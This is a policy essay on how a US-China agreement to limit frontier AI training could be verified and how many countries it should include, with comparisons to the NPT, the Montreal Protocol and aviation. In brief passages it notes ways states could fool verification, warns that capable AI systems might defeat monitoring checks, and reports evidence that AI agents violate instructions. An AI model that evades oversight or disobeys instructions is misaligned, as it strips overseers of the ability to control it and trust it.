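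Each government would declare its chips, sites and large training runs, and inspectors would compare the declaration with sales records, electricity use and what they find on site. They could also repeat a small part of a declared run to see whether they get the same result. A government could cheat by leaving a site off the list, or by declaring false code and data that pass the partial test. Chip makers already keep sales records, but the two countries have no system for exchanging declarations, and researchers are still working on how to detect faked runs.

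Inspections can confirm that a declared site holds the reported number of chips and that a suspected site is just a warehouse. But the inspected country can delay them, or shut down a project and erase its files before the visit. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours of approval, but approval requires the council's consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it, though no state has ever requested one.

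On-chip records would give the closest view of what a chip has been doing. The chip would log traces of its work, and software could compare them with the declaration without revealing the model. Many chips already have some of the necessary security features, but a state with physical access might tamper with the chips or refuse to install the software that creates the logs. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could resist a capable state.

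Network monitoring devices sit outside the chips, so inspectors could add some types to existing data centres. Chips usually exchange far more data when training a model than when answering users. Inspectors could look for that traffic, or fit slow connections that allow a model to run but make large-scale training impractical. Power meters would provide a second check on how hard the chips were working. A cheater might disguise the traffic or use a training method that needs less of it, which is one reason the draft restricts research on such methods. Engineers still have to design and test devices that both governments would trust.

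Interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin almost immediately because they need no new technology. A secret project needs technicians, suppliers and researchers, any of whom might report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. These methods are weakest against a small, loyal team in a country that treats disclosure as treason. The draft agreement offers informants and their families asylum, but it also lets a researcher's own government oversee an interview, so a Chinese engineer would have little reason to be frank in front of a Chinese official.

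Governments can check an agreement using their own intelligence services, which already exist and do not need the other side's permission. Satellites can find construction and power lines, while spies and intercepted messages may reveal a project's purpose. States evade these methods through concealment, secrecy and false trails. Intelligence is also hard to use in public, because a government that shows its evidence may expose its source, and other members of the agreement may suspect that it made the evidence up.

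The methods are more useful together. If each of six methods had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 88%. But a project inside a closed military base, with carefully chosen staff and unregistered chips, could defeat several methods at once, so the real chance could be much lower.

### Military sites

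For sensitive sites, the MIRI draft allows more automated measurement and less access for foreign inspectors. This would make the treaty easier for armed forces and spy agencies to accept, but the checks would be weakest where a government would most likely put a secret project.

As a compromise, the 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors watch the gates of missile factories for 13 years and weigh vehicles or, in some cases, X-ray them, but not enter the plants. That worked because a missile is too large to take out unnoticed. Inspectors at a military data centre would instead have to check what goes in, mainly chips and electricity, because a trained model can be carried out on a hard drive.

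Those totals would not show whether the chips were training a banned model or simulating weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest that equipment vetted by both sides could examine the work confidentially and report only whether it broke a rule. Nobody has yet shown that such equipment can satisfy two rival militaries. The host would have to trust that it was not spying, and the inspectors would have to trust that the host had not tampered with it.

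### Models already released

A limit on new training would not remove models that people have already downloaded. The MIRI draft would let people keep running open-weight models and would limit only further training of them, to 10²³ operations. That takes about 2,900 chip-days, or a month for 100 chips. Violations of this limit would be easier to hide than violations of the main one, because they would require a tenth of the computing.

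Running a model can take even less hardware. Kimi K3 is so large that a group of chips with enough memory to hold its weights would exceed the draft's size limit and have to move to a declared site. Smaller models could run on groups of chips under the limit, and these models are improving.

Scher and colleagues based their design on the models of August 2025, which did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research. That assumption is less safe now that an agent running on Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 has done most of the work of adapting another model to Chinese chips. The agent did not discover a new training method, but the engineering it did is relevant because a secret project needs a lot of engineering.

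If AI systems could do the rest of the research too, a secret project would need chips but few human experts, so interviews and whistleblowers would be much less useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that highly capable AI systems cannot defeat.

### Limits on research

Research is the hardest activity to check because much of it needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers could have produced about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

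Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually have to test them at scale, where the work is easier to detect. Inspectors could review the code for every large run at a declared site and look for methods that nobody had published or approved. A violator without a large secret site would then have much less use for the results of a small experiment, although the review would not reveal the experiment itself.

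Limits on research are also more practical than they first appear, because relatively few people do frontier work. Leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, and Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development. He guesses informally that a legal ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative, and it is little help in predicting what a determined government would do in secret.

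Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, from interviews to software that monitors researchers' work computers. A government could use some of them to suppress legitimate science or watch its critics, and Scher warns of political repression. The danger is especially clear in China, where the state already has wide powers over companies and speech, but other governments would also be tempted to misuse them. A narrow rule that covered only large training runs would be less open to abuse, but it would not stop algorithms from improving.

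### Whether either government would let inspectors in

Neither the United States nor China has publicly accepted intrusive inspection of its AI by the other, and none of the agreements they have announced provides for it. Trump opposes international regulation, so his administration would find it difficult to accept foreign inspectors.

Both countries have, however, accepted intrusive inspection in another field. They joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which in principle lets foreign inspectors visit any site at short notice. But chemical weapons had by then become much less important to both militaries, while AI is becoming more important. An AI inspection could also expose commercial secrets worth billions of dollars.

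The United States would have a further reason to refuse, because under the MIRI draft it would give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues admit. The chip controls show how much Washington values that lead. China would have to reveal where its chips are, including smuggled ones, to a country that is trying to restrict its supply. Each government would therefore agree only if it feared an uncontrolled race more than these losses.

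Technical work can start before that happens. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programmes and having outside experts try to defeat the equipment. The two governments could begin with a harmless test program at one ordinary commercial data centre in each country, where a failed device would reveal few secrets.

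## The case for including many countries

There are good reasons for the United States and China to start by privately negotiating limits and ways to check each other, and to tell the rest of the world afterwards. But this approach suits some kinds of agreement much better than others.

### Why two might be enough

The United States and China have most of what an agreement would limit. Their institutions produced 88% of the world's notable AI models in 2025, according to UN scientific panel figures quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The two countries also have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters.

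A smaller group also has fewer governments that can veto an agreement. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting a given draft, independently of the others, and all of them must agree. Two governments would both accept it about 90% of the time. A group of 29, the number that first signed WAICO's agreement, would all accept it 23% of the time, and all 193 UN members would accept it about once in 20,000 tries. Real governments follow their allies and trade favours, so the true odds are better, but every government with a veto can demand something for not using it.

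Bilateral talks can move quickly when both leaders want a result. Trump and Xi approved the incident channel within days of Bessent's proposal. UN members agreed to start a dialogue on AI governance in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, but the first session, which lasted two days, came nearly two years later. Secrets are also easier to protect between two parties, because every extra inspector or recipient of an incident report could leak them.

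### Why two are not enough

Other countries can suffer from systems they did not help build, as the breach of Australia's health data portal showed. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises its study of the Hugging Face break-in. The study found that a local failure could spread across borders, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, in which states treat a danger to one as a concern for all. It did not predict a severe loss of control. A country exposed to harm has a strong claim to be warned, but a weaker claim to help decide how much computing power an American company may use.

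The suppliers of chips have a stronger claim to be included, because some limits would not work without them. They include ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, two South Korean makers of fast memory, and the Japanese companies that dominate the supply of several chipmaking chemicals. The United States learned how much it needed these countries' cooperation after it restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell many of their machines there until their own governments introduced restrictions in the summer of 2023. Washington has a lot of influence over all these suppliers, but neither it nor Beijing can send inspectors into a South Korean factory without its government's consent.

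Developers can also move to other countries. Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. The United Arab Emirates is building one of the world's largest AI campuses with American partners. A treaty between the United States and China could partly address this by binding American and Chinese companies wherever they operate, but it would not bind a company founded in Abu Dhabi.

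The shortage of chips keeps the number of such companies small for now, but not indefinitely. If algorithms keep improving at their recent rate, a training run that occupies 80,000 H100 chips for a year would need only about 1,000 after four years, which dozens of countries could supply. A limit that only two states accept would therefore become less effective every year.

The remaining argument concerns legitimacy, meaning whether those who must follow a rule accept the right of others to make it. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) gives the UN's version: countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. Yao (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, similarly warns against letting the fastest innovators dictate the rules by default. (Xu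 Yao is a researcher at Fudan University.)

Legitimacy matters partly because it affects whether countries enforce an agreement. If the United States and China alone wrote a cap on AI training, it would stop every other country from catching up with them. Governments that had no part in writing it, such as India's or Brazil's, would have little reason to enforce it against their own companies and could present evasion as a defence of national independence.

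Including more governments would also change what the talks are about. The UN dialogue collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first session. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Mwebantu's *Global AI governance* (2026) reports that Senegal's telecommunications minister, Samba Diouf, called for equitable access at the session and said developing countries should help design AI systems as well as use them. These demands are reasonable, but governments that make them may agree to safety rules only if they get something in return.

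The right number of parties depends on what they are agreeing to. Two governments are enough to open an incident channel. Limits on chips would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan almost from the start. A ten-year limit on training would eventually need to include every country with large data centres.

### What the United Nations has built

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The first, which the United States led in March, called for safe, secure and trustworthy AI in the service of development. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. The second, which China led in July, focused on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Yao notes that it passed unanimously, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States.

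The United States and China each supported the other's resolution, but probably would not have done so if the texts had contained limits. The resolutions are recommendations that do not restrict any model, create inspectors or cover military AI. They are useful mainly as agreed language that later negotiators can quote. The American support dates from the Biden administration.

A third resolution created the scientific panel and the dialogue. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Trump administration let it pass but voted against appointing the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and Paraguay the only other country against. Two Americans and two Chinese sit on the panel anyway, because its members serve in a personal capacity.

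In its preliminary report, published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. It also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel can help most where this expertise is missing. A health ministry in Zambia cannot test Claude or Kimi K3 itself, and it may trust a UN assessment more than one from Washington or Beijing.

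The panel can also work fairly quickly. It released its study of the Hugging Face break-in about ten weeks after the company disclosed the attack. But it cannot require a developer to hand over logs or models. Its mandate also keeps it from prescribing policy, so governments have to decide for themselves how to respond to its findings. Its chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

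The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, drew more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries, according to Donmez (2026) in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to practical measures. But the measures it describes are general, such as adaptive frameworks and stronger cooperation.

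China says the UN should have the central role in governing AI, so the Dialogue suits its stated policy. The United States took part at a working level. Its speaker, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

Two weeks later, Tanner and colleagues brought together experts, some of whom saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for developing countries to influence global AI rules. Others found the discussion abstract. The Dialogue has no power to negotiate a treaty, and its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel's mandate runs for three years. The panel's next annual report will inform that session, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Unless the General Assembly renews the Dialogue, the panel will then keep reporting without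 a regular meeting of governments to discuss its findings.

### Summits, reports and institutes

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. Later summits have included more countries and covered more topics.

| Summit | Main result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
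| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety commitments by companies and a ministerial statement | Signed the statement | Attended but did not sign; Zhipu joined the company commitments |
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A voluntary declaration, mainly on spreading AI's benefits | Signed | Signed |

The number of signatories rose from 28 countries at Bletchley to more than 80 in New Delhi, while catastrophic risk became a smaller part of the agenda. This fits the worry that wide membership dilutes safety but does not prove it, because France and India chose their own themes and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris. The United States signed in New Delhi even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI at the summit, which suggests that the declaration required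 little.

*The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) called for governments to move from symbolic gestures to enforceable commitments. None of the four summits has produced a commitment that one government can enforce against another. But the Seoul promises have had some effect through state law. California now requires large developers to have the kind of safety framework that companies promised in Seoul. A summit can establish a practice that a willing legislature later makes compulsory.

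The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* page describes an advisory panel of 30 countries plus the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich states. The rules require the report to cover where experts disagree and why. Bengio chairs this report too. It overlaps with the UN panel's work but concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel also covers subjects such as jobs, culture and farming. China nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition, but the United States did not. Like the UN panel, the report can inform governments about the research but cannot make anyone act on it.

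Only the network of national AI institutes tests models. The United States convened its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France, Kenya and the EU. When members ran the same tests on the same models, they found that small differences in set-up can change a score, which matters for any treaty that relies on test scores. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, and it now describes its subject as measurement, evaluation and science.

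The network cannot compel a developer to cooperate. Tanner and colleagues report that the American institute has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, but the companies entered into them voluntarily. China is not a member of the network. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched its own international initiative in Geneva, inviting organisations to pool their tests and benchmarks. If the two projects develop separately, a model could pass in one system and fail in the other, and governments would have no agreed way to decide which result to believe.

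Inviting CnAISDA to observe one joint exercise would be an easy way to reduce that danger. The members could choose an open-weight model and a harmless test, such as checking how reliably it answers in several languages, so that neither side would reveal anything secret.

### Three older agreements

Greminger points out that states with very different world views dealt with shared threats in the cases of the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation. But each of those agreements worked for particular reasons, and only some of those reasons apply to AI.

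The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) began with two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, which submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. Other countries then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The treaty took effect in 1970 after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. China condemned it as discriminatory and did not join until 1992.

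States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. The bargain held partly because both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and many of their allies could rely on their protection instead of building their own weapons. It also helped that bomb material is scarce and hard to make, and that the main suppliers coordinated their export rules from the 1970s.

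The system has serious gaps. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then developed a new agreement that gives its inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a better model for stopping dangerous AI from spreading than for slowing the countries that lead its development. The NPT did not cap the American or Soviet arsenals. The two countries did that through separate treaties with each other. More than 50 years later, other NPT members still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their commitment to pursue disarmament. A US-China agreement that restricted everyone else's AI would immediately invite a similar complaint.

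The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required even the main producers of chemicals that damage the ozone layer to cut their output. Every UN member has since joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls.

The Montreal Protocol gave countries reasons to join. Members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, so countries that stayed out lost customers and supplies. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid much of their cost. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Members can also vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, so they don't need a new treaty each time the science changes. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing countries.

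The protocol could take effect only when countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. An AI treaty could use a similar rule based on computing power, but the threshold would have to be chosen carefully. On the UN panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest clusters, China 15% and everyone else 10%. The United States alone would meet a two-thirds threshold, so the treaty could take effect without China. A threshold of 86% would require both countries. But Epoch AI gives China only about 10% of the world's total AI computing power, and by that measure the other countries could pass 86% without it. It would be simpler for the treaty to name both countries as required ratifiers, as the NPT did with its three sponsors.

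The ozone problem was easier than AI in two ways. Limits on ozone-depleting chemicals created a market for substitutes, which chemical companies could sell. A developer that gave up on superintelligence could still sell narrower systems, but investors would probably expect much smaller profits. Scientists can also measure the forbidden chemicals in the air, whereas no monitoring station can detect a training run that way. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one of the chemicals, CFC-11, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

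Countries can set common standards before both great powers take part, as they did in civil aviation. Governments agreed on the Chicago Convention in 1944, which led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO had been setting standards for decades by the time the Soviet Union joined in 1970 and the People's Republic of China began to take part in 1974.

The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and a country that does not follow a standard must say so. ICAO also audits national regulators, but it cannot ground an airline, so enforcement comes from its members. The United States and the European Union restrict airlines from countries with poor safety oversight, which gives those countries a strong reason to improve because their airlines want to fly abroad.

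Having many competent regulators also protects people when the one in the manufacturer's country is slow. On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the second fatal crash of that type of plane in five months. China grounded the plane the next day, and the American regulator followed on 13 March. A country with its own AI testing institute could likewise suspend a foreign model before the developer's government did. That would work for a model that runs on the company's servers, but much less well for open weights that people have already downloaded.

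Aviation investigators also study near misses, and they try to prevent the next crash rather than assign blame. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, names aviation as one of the fields that offer lessons for AI, though she warns that its methods may not be enough for more capable agents. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that most of the countries they assessed lacked stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

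### Four designs

Current proposals fall into four broad designs, and each power tends to favour the one where it already has the most partners. According to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action*, China works through multilateral forums and the United States through alliances among democracies.

| Design | Speed | Coverage | Legitimacy | Enforcement |
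|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two powers first, others later | Fast if the leaders agree, but a quarrel can stop it | Most frontier developers, but not the key chip suppliers at first | Low until others can change the terms | Strong against third countries through chip sales; between the two, mainly retaliation |
| UN-centred system | Slow | Potentially every country | Highest | Weak, since either power can veto action by the Security Council |
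| Body led by China | Quick to set up and to offer training | Chinese developers in principle, but no American ones | Good among its members, low in Washington | None in WAICO so far |
| Coalition of US allies or middle powers | Fairly quick among countries that trust one another | The key chip suppliers; American developers only if Washington accepts limits | Moderate, since it leaves out China and most poor countries | Potentially strong through chips and markets, if members accept the cost |

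The fullest Chinese plan for a UN-centred system is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), which Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led before their 2026 report. Under this plan, the UN's scientific panel would identify and classify risks. Experts would discuss routine risks, specialised organisations would handle those in their own fields, and national leaders would meet about the gravest. A platform with a mandate from the General Assembly would coordinate standards and oversight, and governments could gradually accept binding duties through conventions. In an emergency, countries would jointly suspend risky experiments, halt a model's deployment or freeze funds.

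Matching the level of the talks to the level of risk makes sense, and would stop minor problems from reaching presidents. The emergency powers are much harder to provide. The General Assembly cannot order a company in California or Hangzhou to stop. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Countries would need a new treaty, and the recent UN convention on cybercrime was adopted five years after the decision to draft it. The plan also criticises export controls and rule-making by "small cliques", which is close to Beijing's own language and would not help the plan win support in Washington.

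A body led by China avoids the wait, as WAICO's quick founding showed, but WAICO has no power over American companies and little over Chinese ones. It could still become part of a wider system if it recognised tests done elsewhere and other bodies recognised its tests.

Pax Silica, the American-led alternative, has more industrial strength. It had 24 signatories by August 2026, including the Netherlands, Germany and the EU. Its members could in principle make safety checks a condition for buying chips. So far they have used it to secure supplies, and at its June summit the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, so countries do not always have to choose a side.

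Middle powers such as South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Britain, Canada and India could also act without the United States. They do not lead in frontier AI, but they have technology, markets or diplomatic weight that the leaders need. Together they could refuse chipmaking equipment to a developer that rejected inspection, or keep its models out of their markets. This would be risky because many of them rely on American military protection, and the best machines from the Dutch company ASML contain a light source from California. Their influence is therefore better suited to asking for testing and information than to forcing the United States or China to stop.

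Annalena Baerbock, who presided over the General Assembly during the Geneva session, said that groups of countries need not wait for all 193 members to agree, according to Donmez. The example of aviation supports her view for standards that members can enforce at their own borders. The example does not extend to a limit on frontier training, because a coalition that lacked either the United States or China would leave at least one of the main developers free to continue.

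The most promising way to negotiate such a limit is to follow the sequence that produced the NPT. The two powers would write a first draft, because no agreement would work without them. Before it took effect, they would open it to changes by other countries, starting with the chip suppliers. The draft would have to limit the two powers too, to avoid the main grievance against the NPT. It would also need something like the ozone fund to attract poorer countries, perhaps to pay for computing power and testing institutes. The UN's AI fund might eventually help, but in July Baerbock said it was too early to discuss figures.

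A warning system can expand to more countries much sooner. The United States and China could promise that when an AI incident affects a third country, whichever of them learns of it first will also tell that country. This would need no new organisation, and governments could nominate contact points as they already do for nuclear accidents. Australia would have an obvious reason to be among the first to sign up.
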